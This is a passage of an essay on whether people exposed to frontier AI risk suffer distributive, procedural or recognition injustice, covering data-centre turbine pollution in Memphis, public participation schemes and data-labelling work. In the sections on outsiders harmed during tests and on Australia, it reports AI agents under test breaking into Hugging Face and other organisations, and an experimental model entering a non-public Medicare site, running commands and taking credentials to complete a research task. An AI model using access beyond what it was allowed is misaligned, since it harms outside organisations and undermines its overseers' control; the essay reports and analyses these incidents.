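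The standard is easier to apply to the Dutch risk model than to the pictures of doctors. The Dutch case involved one authority, a known indicator, and a group of people whom the indicator put under suspicion. An investigator could read the rule, as she could read the river agency's manual. A general-purpose image generator has no rule requiring it to draw doctors as men, and the pattern appears only across many pictures.

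### One risk score and six ideas of justice

The language of justice has also spread among people who design and study computer systems. Rydenfelt and Nelimarkka (2026), in *Mapping justice as a plural and contested concept in human-computer interaction*, report that papers using the term "social justice" became more common in the 2020s at CHI and DIS, two of the field's conferences. Reviews have found that this work discusses racial, reproductive, economic and environmental justice, among others. The spread of the general term does not show that designers now distinguish distribution, procedure and recognition. One framework for robot design calls for equitable distribution but does not specify whether that means distribution according to need or achievement.

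Rydenfelt and Nelimarkka compare six conceptions of justice by asking what each would make of COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether an offender will commit another crime:

- A utilitarian would weigh the harm of detention against the harm of release. COMPAS is closest to this view, since it estimates the harm of release.
- A defender of fundamental rights might reject the program altogether, because a defendant can dispute what she is accused of doing but not what a computer expects her to do.
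- A socialist system would assess needs, such as those of a child whose only parent is in jail.
- A capitalist system would put a price on liberty, as American bail already does.
- A communitarian would take the standards from the community concerned.
- An advocate of social justice, in the narrow sense used here, would let the groups that bear most of the errors help decide what the program measures and whether courts use it at all.

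Correcting COMPAS's error rates would therefore satisfy only some critics. The comparison supports van Uffelen and her co-authors' point that naming a dimension does not supply a standard. It is less neutral about the dimensions themselves, because it presents all six as conceptions of distributive justice and lists recognition and participation among the goods to distribute, which Young would have objected to.

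Their discussion of gentrification shows that people can also disagree about what counts as a fair say. Online reviews and property listings help shape a neighbourhood's reputation, and can make it fashionable while rents rise beyond what long-term residents can afford. A defender of equal rights would remove whatever keeps people from contributing, so that newcomers and long-term residents have the same voice, while an advocate of social justice would give more prominence to residents who may have to leave. Both could call their design procedurally fair, but the designers of a website that ranks reviews have to choose one.

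## Whether people exposed to frontier AI risk bear an unfair share

The Dutch parents could show their debts and point to other parents who had none. People exposed to AI can make a similar comparison for some burdens but not others. Smoke from a data centre's power plant falls mostly on particular places. AI systems under test have broken into the computers of organisations that had no part in the tests. A catastrophe might affect everybody. Grouping these burdens together can make a catastrophe look as unequally shared as the smoke.

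### The turbines behind Colossus

Elon Musk's company xAI, now called SpaceXAI, has two data centres in Memphis, Tennessee. *Musk’s xAI gets air permit for Memphis supercomputer* (Wittenberg, 2025) reports that the company ran as many as 35 gas turbines at the first, Colossus 1, for six months before it applied for a permit, and that none had controls on smog-forming pollution. The company later removed 20 turbines and got a permit for 15. A county board upheld the permit by six votes to one in December 2025, according to Tri-State Defender.

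The second, Colossus 2, draws its power from Southaven, Mississippi, about a mile away across the state line. In July 2025 Mississippi's environmental regulator considered turbines on flatbed trailers "mobile" and said they needed no air permit. The company had at least 27 on site by April 2026 and 69 by August. Only 14 had selective catalytic reduction (SCR), which removes most of the nitrogen oxides from the exhaust. In March 2026 the regulator approved 41 permanent turbines at the site, all with SCR. Their construction is late, and most of the temporary units without SCR may now stay until sometime between March and July 2027.

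Two teams have used satellites to study the pollution. Qiang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center*, found that nitrogen dioxide around the turbines was about 50% higher in spring 2026 than in the same months of the two previous years, the most anomalous increase at any of 656 US urban locations since 2020. But the teams disagree about how much the turbines emit. Qiang and colleagues added up the likely emissions of each unit and estimated 216 kg of nitrogen oxides an hour for April to July. Gauld, Varon and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space*, used satellite images to estimate 870 ± 165 kg an hour for the months after February, about 19 times what they would expect from the permanent plant under its permit.

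Both papers are preprints, and their estimates cover different periods. Gauld and colleagues' average includes a peak of about 1,250 kg in August. They also multiplied their raw figure by 1.78, because their method underestimates emissions at power plants with known output. Even the raw figure, 489 kg, is more than twice the other team's, so these differences probably don't explain the whole gap.

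Qiang and colleagues define a hotspot where nitrogen dioxide rose by more than a set amount. About 116,000 people live in it, two-thirds of them in Tennessee. The table compares the hotspot's residents with those of the two counties around the site.

| | Hotspot | Shelby County, Tennessee | DeSoto County, Mississippi |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Non-Hispanic Black residents | 76% | 52% | 33% |
| Residents below the poverty line | 27% | 18% | 10% |

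This case looks like Eastfield, and the evidence is better in one respect than in the siting studies Been reviewed, because the neighbourhoods clearly came before the turbines. The figures don't show that xAI chose the site because of who lived nearby, but someone can argue that the shares are unfair without showing that.

Who bears the larger share still depends on which harm is counted. Qiang and colleagues estimate that the turbines cause about 4.4 premature deaths a year through fine particles, which form from nitrogen oxides over hours as the wind carries them. Only half of these deaths occur within about 150 km of the turbines. Tennessee has 35% of the deaths, Mississippi 18%, and the rest of the country 47%. Most of the people killed by these particles are therefore not those who breathe the extra nitrogen dioxide. The estimate leaves out childhood asthma from nitrogen dioxide and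 the particles that the turbines emit directly, and the neighbours probably bear more of both. If Gauld and colleagues are right about emissions, and deaths rise in proportion, the total is nearer 18 deaths a year.

One defence of xAI is that it benefits Memphis. According to The Independent's *NAACP files intent to sue Elon Musk's xAI company*, xAI said that it was paying millions in local taxes, had created hundreds of jobs and was spending $80 million on a water recycling plant in the city. Those benefits are spread across the city, so a family in the hotspot may see few of them. A better defence is that grid power kills people too. Qiang and colleagues find that xAI's turbines do about as much damage per unit of electricity as the regional grid, once sulphur dioxide and directly emitted particles are counted, because the grid still burns coal. If so, buying the electricity from the grid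 would have moved the deaths without preventing many. Gauld and colleagues' estimates, however, would make the turbines considerably worse than the grid.

But the company had a third option, which was to fit SCR to every turbine. Qiang and colleagues estimate that this would prevent 88% of the deaths. Over one or two years, the assumed stay for a temporary turbine under the rules, the avoided damage would be worth less than the cost of SCR. Over 30 years on a new turbine, it would be worth about one and a half times the cost, but only if Mississippi counts deaths in other states. If it counts only its own, the benefit falls to less than a third of the cost. A board that minimises total cost would therefore want SCR on new turbines if it counted damage across the whole country and the turbine's whole working life. Boards that seek equal new burdens, or give priority to the worst off, would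 want it sooner. The Southern Environmental Law Center claims that people near Colossus 1 already faced four times the national average cancer risk.

The civil rights organisation NAACP sued over the Southaven turbines in April 2026. On 19 October Judge Debra Brown let the US Justice Department join the case but refused to let it end the suit. IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Tried to Shut Down Pollution Lawsuit* reports that the department had called the turbines a matter of national security. On 30 October Brown also refused the company's request to dismiss the suit and held that the turbines were not mobile sources. She had not yet ruled on whether to stop the turbines while the case continued, according to The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive* (2026). The regulator answered that it was not a party to the case and that the order did not bind it,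 according to La Nación's *SpaceXAI started Southaven data center construction without water permits, Mississippi alleges*. In November it affirmed its permits for the permanent plant. Setty's *Feds Seek Appeal On Bid To End NAACP's XAI Pollution Suit* (2026) reports that on 30 November the federal government asked for permission to appeal.

As in Kettleman City, the legal dispute is about permits. The NAACP could win an order for the best available controls without any judge deciding whether the people of south Memphis bear too much of the pollution.

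Memphis residents have a strong distributive complaint about emissions from the data centre's turbines. This is separate from frontier AI risk, because the turbines would emit the same gases if the data centre streamed films. The Memphis case therefore doesn't show that the risk of an AI catastrophe is unfairly shared.

### Outsiders harmed during AI tests

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April. A malicious software package from one of the models also ran on 15 systems, according to *Anthropic says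 Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026).

The people harmed were outsiders who had to deal with the intrusions, while the developers ran the tests for their own purposes. The developers had a setback too, since OpenAI later paused part of its training for two weeks, but they could at least weigh that setback against what they hoped to learn.

These outsiders have a clear grievance, but most of it doesn't depend on how the burden is shared. If a builder drops a brick through someone's roof, the owner can demand a new roof no matter how many other houses were hit. She also has a distributive complaint if builders regularly save money by leaving off the netting and other people pay for the roofs. The two disclosed incidents partly fit this second case, because people outside the companies bore the consequences of poorly contained tests. Under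 the principle that those who benefit should bear the burdens, the developers would pay for the damage, and perhaps for insurance against the next breach.

The incidents do not support the further claim that such harm falls mainly on the disadvantaged. Hugging Face is itself an AI company and disclosed the attack before OpenAI had traced it. A small charity might never learn of an intrusion unless the developer told it. That is a reason to expect unequal harm in future, but there have been too few victims to show a pattern.

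### The objection that everyone shares the risk

Suppose an AI system might kill everybody. The developer's chief executive, her children and a farmer in Malawi would all face the same chance of being killed. Residents of Eastfield could compare their share with Westfield's, but here nobody has a smaller share. The people exposed therefore have no reason to call their share unfair, though they may have good reason to be frightened or angry.

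The usual reply is that people who bear the same risk can still gain unequally from it. Suppose a project has a 1% chance of killing everyone, but if it goes well, each of its 1,000 shareholders gains £1 million and everyone else saves £100. Each shareholder then stands to gain 10,000 times as much as a non-shareholder. Users are somewhere in between, since many get something useful for little or no money.

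This reply identifies grounds for complaint, but they have less to do with the risk than it seems. If a government taxed the shareholders and paid everybody an equal dividend, the gains would be as equal as the risk, but the chance of death would still be 1%. Anyone who still objected would have to think that the risk is too large or that the wrong people chose to take it.

The developers can also answer that some gains will reach everyone. Suppose AI research lowers each person's chance of dying of cancer from 20% to 15%. For most people, including those who own no shares, that reduction outweighs a 1% risk of catastrophe. A patient near a good hospital can use a new drug years before one who lives a day's journey from a scanner, which is the problem of conversion factors again, but everyone can still be better off.

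The medical argument is weak because it compares fast AI development with none. Suppose a more cautious programme would deliver the same drug ten years later at a tenth of the risk. Then the faster programme adds 0.9 percentage points of risk to bring treatment only ten years sooner. Earlier treatment could matter a great deal to someone who has cancer now and very little to a healthy child, so people have quite different stakes in the speed of development. A benefit that eventually reaches everyone can therefore justify building the technology without justifying the speed.

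### Poorer countries, the young and people not yet born

Poorer states can protect themselves less, so they would probably bear more of the risk from AI disasters that fall short of killing everyone. If someone used AI to design a virus, for example, a country with vaccine factories might lose 1% of its people and a country without them 4%. This would be an ordinary unfair distribution, and the county's three standards would all apply to it. The argument doesn't extend to a catastrophe that kills everyone, because by assumption no protection works.

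Wealth doesn't always protect a country, however. If a failure of AI systems stopped payments and cut off access to hospital records, it would do the most damage where people relied on those systems, while a clinic that still used paper might be barely affected. Which countries are most exposed therefore depends on the kind of disaster. The reply is plausible for pandemics and cyberattacks but doesn't establish that poorer countries bear more of the risk from frontier AI in general.

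Age affects how much people stand to lose, even in a catastrophe that would kill everyone. If there is a 5% chance of one next year, a 20-year-old with 60 years left loses 3 years of life on average, and an 80-year-old with 8 years left loses about 5 months. Their burdens are equal if we count deaths, but the younger person's is about seven times as large if we count years of life. As in the siting cases, the result depends largely on what is counted. The young also have more to gain if AI turns out well, so years of life alone don't show that they get a bad deal. They have a stronger case for asking for a slower pace, because they would probably still be alive to enjoy the benefits if AI came later, and many older people would not.

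If everybody dies, it is hard to say who has received an unfair share. Future people might seem to have the most at stake, since there could be so many of them, but they would never exist. One can think human extinction terrible without thinking it unfair to anyone. The case is stronger if people survive in a badly damaged world, because later generations would bear the damage after the investors who profited had died. Shrader-Frechette raised the same complaint about nuclear waste at Yucca Mountain. A philosopher might still object that different people would have been born without the catastrophe, so the survivors' descendants can't say that they themselves would have been better off.

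Another way to answer the objection is to stop comparing people. A threshold for bodily health, for example, could limit the risk of death that people may impose on others. If the limit is 1 in 1,000 and the AI project imposes a risk of 1 in 100, everyone bears too much risk, including the chief executive. This avoids the objection entirely, but the complaint then depends on the size of the risk, which nobody can measure.

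### How likely is a catastrophe?

People who have thought for years about the probability of an AI catastrophe disagree enormously. Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that a superintelligent machine built with anything like present techniques would kill everyone. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, in September 2025 put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%. In a 2023 survey that Grace and colleagues published in 2025 as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the median AI researcher put the chance of human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power at 5%. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, treat a catastrophe from AI systems with the wrong goals as the most speculative of the risks they discuss.

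These aren't estimates of quite the same event, since things could go very badly without humans dying out. They also differ in kind from the county's figures, because an engineer can check a 1 in 1,000 risk from smoke against death records, but nobody has a record of past AI catastrophes.

Whether the benefits of frontier AI make up for its risk depends heavily on the probability of death. For a person with 40 years left to live, a 5% chance of immediate death shortens life by 2 years on average. A 1 in 10,000 chance shortens it by about a day and a half, which a modest medical advance would more than outweigh. The gains are unequal at either probability, but at the lower one the objection becomes an ordinary complaint about who profits from a new technology.

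A claim about risk also differs from a claim about harm. The new plant in Eastfield will kill about ten residents, even if nobody can name them beforehand. With a 5% chance of extinction, most probably nobody will die of it. Either nobody is harmed or everyone dies, so someone who judges fairness only by the burdens people end up with would find equality in both cases. To call their exposure unfair, people therefore have to argue that imposing a chance of death can itself wrong them, as many would say of a driver who speeds past a school and hits nobody.

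That view is reasonable, but it doesn't make every risk a wrong. Drivers who keep to the speed limit also impose some risk on children, and few people think they owe an apology. Whether the risk is wrong depends on how large it is, what it is for, and whether the driver could easily have slowed down. People exposed to AI risk can raise all of these points without agreeing on a probability. Under Shrader-Frechette's presumption of equality, a developer would also have to justify the gap between its own gains and everyone else's. A developer whose chief executive takes a 25% chance of disaster seriously can hardly reply that the risk is too small to discuss, even though his figure covers the whole industry, not just his company's models.

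## Whether people exposed to frontier AI risk are excluded from decisions

A developer may have a good justification for exposing people to a risk and still never give them that justification. If Hunold and Young are right, those people could then complain of exclusion even if everyone on Earth faced the same risk. The strength of their complaint depends on who learns of a decision to train or release a model, when they learn of it, whether they have the resources to assess it, and whether they can change it.

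### Twelve weeks before Australia knew

In June 2026 OpenAI was training and testing an experimental model that it did not intend to release. One of the model's tasks was to find government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the Australian state of Victoria. According to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), which reproduces much of the company's account, the model had difficulty finding the figures and discovered a way into the non-public part of a statistics website for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. It ran commands there, retrieved internal files and credentials, and wrote files. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached anyone's medical records.

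The damage was minor, as Prime Minister Anthony Albanese later said, but OpenAI did not tell the government about the breach until 12 weeks after it happened. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* reports that the model got in on 18 June, that OpenAI learned of this in August, and that it emailed the government at a publicly available address on 10 September. Albanese made the breach public later that month. On 6 October Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney.

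The government therefore heard about the breach 84 days after it happened. OpenAI didn't know about it for roughly the first eight weeks, and for the last four it knew but wanted to establish more of the facts first. A law requiring companies to report breaches at once would have removed only the last four weeks. Shortening the first eight would have required better monitoring. OpenAI says its current systems would have caught the model, and KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that the company told the state of New South Wales about a later breach within 48 hours.

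Australia also depended on OpenAI to admit its mistake. In Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, Kwon agrees that the Medicare breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email. By October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations around the world about incidents involving its agents. Some of them may also have had no way of knowing that there was anything to ask about.

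An email sent after a breach also comes too late to meet Shrader-Frechette's standard of informed consent. OpenAI could have announced beforehand that it was running experimental models on the live internet without the full safeguards of its public products, even though it could hardly have warned Australians of a break-in to a Medicare website that it did not expect its model to commit. It has since blocked live internet access in these research environments, which suggests the arrangement was worth questioning in advance.

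### Too late for the model, early for the law

An incinerator doesn't pollute while the county is designing it, so a hearing before construction is early enough. But the Medicare breach happened during the development of a model that was never going to be released, so a public hearing on every release would not have covered it. If people are to have a say before they are exposed, some of the discussion has to take place before training.

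This is difficult because a developer can't be sure what a model will be able to do until it has trained it. The county can publish an emissions study based on similar plants, but a developer may have only a forecast. A single hearing before training would therefore rest on poor information, and a single hearing before release would come after people had already been exposed to some of the risk. Hunold's condition of consultation over time fits AI better. For example, there could be one discussion of the safeguards before training and another once the test results are in.

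The October hearing came too late to affect the June tests, just as the Eastfield hearing came after the vote, but it could still affect the next law. The committee was due to hear over four days from the companies, academics, unions, artists, AI safety organisations and banks. The government was already considering a duty to report such incidents, which both OpenAI and Anthropic said they would welcome.

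It is unclear how much the witnesses influenced the government. The 18 recommendations it accepted in November came from a separate review. The *Terms of Reference* that the prime minister's department (PM&C) issued in September lists only government bodies as participants. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government published the recommendations but not the full report, apparently for national security reasons.

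People also need resources to make use of information. OpenAI said in the autumn that it was spending more than $500,000 a day on computing to search about 50 petabytes of records for misbehaviour by its models. A citizens' group given all those records would have the same information as OpenAI but could not afford the search needed to find the Medicare breach. Someone independent therefore has to read the records on the public's behalf. Australia plans to have its AI Safety Institute, a government body, assess models, but the country's professional society for technology workers has asked where the government will find people able to do it.

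### A duty to tell the government

OpenAI broke no Australian rule by waiting. The two companies acknowledged to parliament that they could choose whether to tell anyone, according to The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026). Kwon said that OpenAI had been trying to work out a standard for its voluntary actions. A voluntary standard can be strict, and 48 hours is fairly quick, but the company can relax it without asking anyone.

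The government intends to replace this discretion with law in 2027. A new regulator would be able to penalise companies that fail to report incidents quickly or refuse independent checks of their models. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), a blog post based on the official documents and press reports, adds that companies might have to publish their safety frameworks. The review also suggested making it a crime for a company to develop a model that does harm without taking reasonable steps to prevent that harm.

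These plans would help considerably, but they would mostly help the government. Officials would receive incident reports and might keep them secret, as they did with the full review. The public would get the safety frameworks, but nobody outside government would get a vote on a model, or even a right to a hearing before a company trains one. Of the four powers that people call participation, the plans would give the public some information but no new power to be consulted, share authority or veto a decision.

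Few people can judge a safety test, which is a good reason to let experts estimate the risk but a weaker reason to let them decide whether it is worth taking. Even if everyone accepts the experts' figures, a cancer patient and a healthy 20-year-old have different stakes in how fast AI develops. An evaluator who approves or blocks a model is choosing between their interests, and her training in computer science doesn't qualify her to make that choice.

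### What polls can show about who should decide

Perhaps people would be happy to leave even that choice to experts. Rose (2026), in *Toward Representative AI Governance*, cites a survey in which Americans trusted independent experts more than the federal government or the industry to handle AI safeguards. He also reports that nearly eight in ten Americans consider it urgent for the government to pursue AI regulation. In Australia, a JWS Research survey of August 2026 found that 44% of people saw AI as a risk and 17% as an opportunity, while 28% were conflicted and 10% unsure.

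The articles that report these results don't give the exact questions or the number of people asked, so the figures are rough. They also don't show who people want to make the decisions. Someone who wants regulation may want parliament, a regulator or a citizens' panel to write it, and people who trust experts more than companies might prefer a third option that the survey didn't offer. A more useful survey would describe a particular decision, such as whether to release a model with a stated risk, and ask whether the company, experts, elected politicians or a panel of citizens should make it.

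If most people did choose the experts, expert oversight would draw some authority from the public's choice. People who chose otherwise would have been outvoted, but their choices would have been counted.

### Trials of public input

Several developers have asked members of the public how AI should behave. In 2023 Anthropic recruited about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for its model Claude, in a project called Collective Constitutional AI. The company removed duplicates, adapted the principles slightly, and used them to train a research model. It later used one clause to train a publicly available model. Meta held Community Forums with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, and these have grown into a joint project in which several companies ask people around the world how to design AI.

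*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) offers a scale for judging how much power such exercises transfer from the company or government that would otherwise decide alone. The table applies the scale's levels to an invented case in which a company is deciding whether to release a model.

| Level | What the public process does | The release decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Nothing | The company decides alone |
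| 1 | Informs | The company asks a panel for advice when it likes, and interprets the answer |
| 2 | Specifies | The panel's decision stands unless the company amends or vetoes it under rules set beforehand |
| 3 | Binds | The company must follow the panel if it feasibly can |
| 4 | Starts automatically | A binding panel meets whenever a model passes an agreed danger mark |
| 5 | Governs itself | The public system also decides when and how panels meet |

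At level 2 the company holds the veto, whereas in Eastfield the town would have held it. Level 4 matters most for frontier AI, because a company at level 3 can avoid a binding answer by not asking the question.

By these definitions, Collective Constitutional AI looks like level 1, since Anthropic set the task and chose what to use. That is better than token voice, because a clause from the exercise reached a model in use. But the participants were deciding how a model should behave after somebody had decided to build it. Their position was roughly that of Eastfield's residents if the county asked them only what colour to paint the incinerator, though a model's principles affect its users much more than the paint would affect residents.

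Ovadya and his co-authors do not recommend the highest level everywhere. They warn that a binding decision from a badly informed or unrepresentative panel can be worse than advice, and they ask whether a process can withstand manipulation. If a release is worth billions of dollars, a company or a rival state would have good reason to influence the panel.

Later trials include a civic assembly on AI in Snohomish, panels in Utah, and Engaged California. Rose, who worked on Meta's programme, presents them as signs of a more representative way of governing AI, but doesn't name any decision about a model that they changed. His main evidence of success is that citizens' trust in Taiwan increased from 9% in 2014 to 70% in 2020 after the government introduced digital tools for public participation. Much else changed in those years, including the party in power, and trust can increase without people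 gaining influence, as the experiments on voice suggest. Rose would also leave matters the public can't see, such as national security, to experts. Governments often treat severe AI risks as matters of national security, so his proposal might exclude the public from the decisions that expose it to the most danger.

Cohen and Suzor (2024) are more sceptical of such trials. In *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, they point out that the company usually chooses the participants and the questions, and keeps the right to judge whether a recommendation is feasible. It can also leave out anything that threatens its business. They want the public to be able to challenge a company's decisions as well as advise on them. For this, they argue, people need the capacity to organise, reviewers who are separate from the decision-makers, and information that does not come from the company.

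The residents of Kettleman City could meet as neighbours, had free lawyers and could go to a court that the county did not control. People exposed to AI risk are scattered across the world and may not know they are exposed. A right to challenge decisions also works best when mistakes can be corrected. A judge can set aside a permit and make a county start again, but an appeal cannot undo a catastrophe. People would therefore need to be able to challenge a dangerous step before it happens, and someone would have to announce it in time.

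### Whether elected governments already speak for the public

Most people in a democracy never take part in decisions about medicines or aircraft, and few of them feel excluded. They elect a government that appoints regulators, and they can vote it out. A defender of present arrangements can say the same of AI. Australians did not have to study OpenAI's records, because their representatives questioned the company and are now preparing a law. If a legislature leaves developers free to decide, that is also an elected body's decision, and citizens who dislike it can vote for a different party.

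This defence works reasonably well for people who live in the country that governs the developer. Voting is still an imprecise way to influence AI policy, since a voter who wants stricter AI rules may dislike everything else about the party that offers them. A government also can't act on a breach it doesn't know about. But neither problem means that representation fails in principle, and better reporting would help governments learn of breaches.

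The defence is much weaker for everyone else. OpenAI is an American company, and about 4% of the world's people live in the United States. Even if Congress debated a model thoroughly and approved it by a fair vote, about 96% of the people exposed to a worldwide catastrophe would have had no vote for anyone in Congress. The turbines in Southaven present the same problem on a small scale, since Mississippi approved them but much of their pollution reaches people in Tennessee.

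Foreign governments can speak for their own citizens, as Australia's did. But even though Australia has customers and investment to offer, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to appear and sent Kwon. A poorer country with few paying users might get no reply to the same summons. Many other people live under governments they did not elect and that may not represent them. IHRB's *AI backlash is brewing* (2026), an article from a business and human rights institute, observes that those most exposed to harm are underrepresented in the international processes too. It calls for shared safety standards, independent audits and disclosure of risks before deployment.

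However, foreigners can't have a vote on everything that affects them. A rise in American interest rates can cost people their jobs in other countries, and no state could govern if it needed the approval of everyone its decisions affected. People exposed to AI risk therefore need a more specific basis for claiming a say, such as the severity of the harm, and even then they may be entitled to less than a vote. A government could publish the risks of a model in several languages, accept objections from abroad, and answer them before it let a developer proceed. This would give a farmer in Malawi less power than Eastfield should have had over its incinerator, but more than OpenAI gave the Australian government in June.

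### Whether asking for consent would forbid all innovation

If imposing a risk of death without consent is wrong, a developer seems to need the agreement of everybody alive. Even if only one person in a million refused, there would be 8,000 refusals among 8 billion people, and any one of them could stop the project. The same rule would have stopped railways, vaccination and cars. It would also let one person block a new drug that patients want, so refusing also imposes something on others.

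The objection is decisive against giving every individual a veto, but it is much weaker against the claim that people should take part in the decision. Hunold and Young's argument relies only on the claim about participation. Even Shrader-Frechette's requirement of consent is only prima facie, meaning that other considerations can override it.

Cars are also a poor precedent for leaving the decision to developers. Carmakers don't ask each pedestrian for permission, but legislatures that pedestrians help elect set speed limits, license drivers and require insurance. A driver who injures someone can be made to pay. People therefore tolerate small risks from strangers under rules they had some chance to influence, and with some prospect of compensation. A developer that wants the same tolerance for a much larger risk would need at least comparable rules, and compensation would be impossible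 if a catastrophe killed everyone.

A more moderate critic could drop the veto and still worry that a frightened majority might block a technology that would have saved many lives. More Australians see AI as a risk than as an opportunity. Defenders of public decisions often answer that a country can reverse a mistaken delay at the next vote but can't reverse a catastrophe. However, the deaths of patients during the delay are also irreversible. The difference in reversibility is clearest for extinction, which would end every later chance to decide. It gives little reason to delay a model whose worst plausible failure is a burst of computer intrusions.

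A developer may finally argue that while it waits for the public, a less careful rival will go ahead. That is a reason to bind all developers by the same rule, where one government or a group of governments can do so. If the rival is beyond their reach, waiting might increase the danger. But a developer that takes one risk to avoid another is still choosing for the people exposed to both, and if it has a good case, it could put that case to them before training begins.

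## Whether people exposed to frontier AI risk are denied equal standing

A developer that never justifies its actions to the people it exposes to risk might simply be in a hurry, but those people may suspect something worse, that the developer does not think it owes them an answer. This complaint is about recognition and is harder to establish than a complaint about exclusion.

On Fraser's status model, people exposed to frontier AI risk are denied equal standing only if an institutionalised pattern ranks them as less than full partners in social life. Being at risk or going unheard once is not enough. Suppose a company plans a data centre, and the notices of the public hearing for one street get lost in the post. It is unfair that the residents miss the hearing, but nobody has ranked them below anyone else. If the county had instead sent notices only to property owners for thirty years,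 because officials assumed that tenants had no real stake in the town, tenants could point to that rule as an institutionalised pattern. Fraser's own examples include police forces that treat Black people as likely criminals.

A claimant should also be able to say what would still be wrong if she had a fair share of the harm and a fair say in the decision. If the county started inviting the tenants but kept calling them "transients" in its planning documents, they would still have a complaint.

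Engelmann and Susser apply Fraser's standard to AI and put the burden of proof on claimants, but they write about how generative AI portrays social groups. Published studies of AI use the language of recognition for workers who label data. For residents near data centres, people in other countries and the general public, the argument that they are denied equal standing has to rest mostly on general theory.

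### Living near a data centre

According to the Institute for Human Rights and Business, communities near planned data centres often report being consulted by companies but rarely feel heard. Technology companies have also lobbied successfully for provisions in EU law that keep information about the energy and water use of individual data centres from communities, researchers and journalists.

Neither fact shows misrecognition. Consulting residents without giving them influence is a procedural wrong. The secrecy provisions apply equally to a journalist in a rich suburb and the family beside the plant, so they don't give the family lower standing than anyone else. IHRB recommends community benefit agreements, in which a company makes enforceable promises on issues such as local jobs and environmental protection. Residents who had the figures and such an agreement would have little left to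 complain about.

In some places, people exposed to frontier AI risk may be denied equal standing. The people living around xAI's turbines near Memphis are disproportionately Black and poor. This could be because officials took their health less seriously, but it could also be because the company only looked for cheap land, so the claim is unproven without further evidence. It would be much stronger if a consultants' report had recommended looking for poorer neighbourhoods for data centres, as one did for California's waste authorities, or if records showed that a regulator answered complaints from white suburbs within a week and complaints from Black neighbourhoods within a year.

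### Labelling the data

Training a model to avoid violent text usually requires people to read and label such text. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (Pidoux, Tighanimine and colleagues, 2025) identified 17 large firms that employ people for data work, including social media moderation, in 43 of Africa's 55 countries. The firms' clients are mostly North American and European. The study cites a Time investigation that found Kenyan employees of one contractor, Sama, earned less than $2 an hour classifying disturbing material to train ChatGPT. *'AI Is African Intelligence'* (Koebler, 2026) reports that Kenyan workers are still underpaid and that a Data Labelers Association is fighting back.

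A complaint about low pay alone is a complaint about distribution. Contractors choose countries partly because labour is cheap there, and they might pay just as little to people they admired. The recognition complaint is about how the industry treats the work. *Reimagining Data Work* (2026), which describes feminist annotation workshops, draws on Miceli and Posada's argument that data work is undervalued and largely invisible, which maintains the impression that AI is fully automated. Pidoux and colleagues add that confidentiality clauses kept workers isolated, and that definitions of the job list its tasks but omit the skills it requires.

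Suppose a data-labelling contractor doubles the pay and lets the union negotiate conditions, but its client still advertises the model as fully automated, and labellers still may not tell their next employer what they did. Something would still be wrong, despite the better pay and the say in conditions. A sceptic can answer that confidentiality protects trade secrets and binds well-paid engineers too. That answer fails if engineers may put the model on their CVs and labellers may not. If neither group may, the confidentiality clause is evidence of secrecy rather than of the labellers' lower rank.

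The most striking evidence is that African contractors moderate content mainly for English-speaking markets, while the platforms spend little or nothing on moderation in many of the regions where those contractors operate. A moderator could spend her day removing hate speech for readers abroad and then find her own feed full of it. Advertising revenue might explain this without any contempt for Africans, but under the status model people can be denied equal standing without contempt.

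This is the best supported of the four claims, though the evidence has clear limits. Pidoux and colleagues received 81 answers to a questionnaire that they designed around the organising goals of the African Content Moderators Union. Five of the eight authors are officers of the union who used to work for Sama or Majorel, another contractor, so they know things about the job that outsiders don't but also have a stake in the findings. A comparison of people doing the same task for the same client in Europe and in Africa would be more persuasive. It would strongly support the claim if the Europeans had counselling, job titles and promotion that the Africans lacked, whereas equally poor conditions for everyone would look more like an ordinary case of bad pay.

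But the labellers, like the people who breathe the turbines' exhaust, object to how companies make AI, not to frontier AI risk. They could make the same complaint if the finished model were perfectly safe.

### Fraser's idea of misframing

About 185 former Facebook moderators who worked in Nairobi are suing Meta and its contractors. Much of the dispute so far has been about whether a Kenyan court may hear their complaint against Meta. Meta argued that it could not be sued in Kenya because it had no activities there and did not employ the moderators directly, according to TRT World's *Meta can be sued over poor working conditions*. The Court of Appeal rejected this argument in September 2024. In April 2026 a labour court ordered a Meta director to appear for cross-examination, allAfrica's *Kenya* reports. The case was before the court again on 19 October, according to Radio Generation's *184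 former Facebook moderators take Meta labour dispute to court* (2026), and the allegations, which include forced labour, remain unproven.

People used to take for granted that justice concerned what the citizens of one state owed each other, but now they also argue about who counts. *Re-framing Justice in a Globalizing World* (Fraser, 2005) uses the term "misframing" for the injustice that occurs when the boundary of a political community wrongly excludes some people from making claims of justice in it. Fraser thinks the injustice remains even if those people belong to another state, as long as the division puts some relevant aspect of justice beyond their reach. A farmer in Malawi can petition his government for a road, but that government has no authority over a model that a company is training in California.

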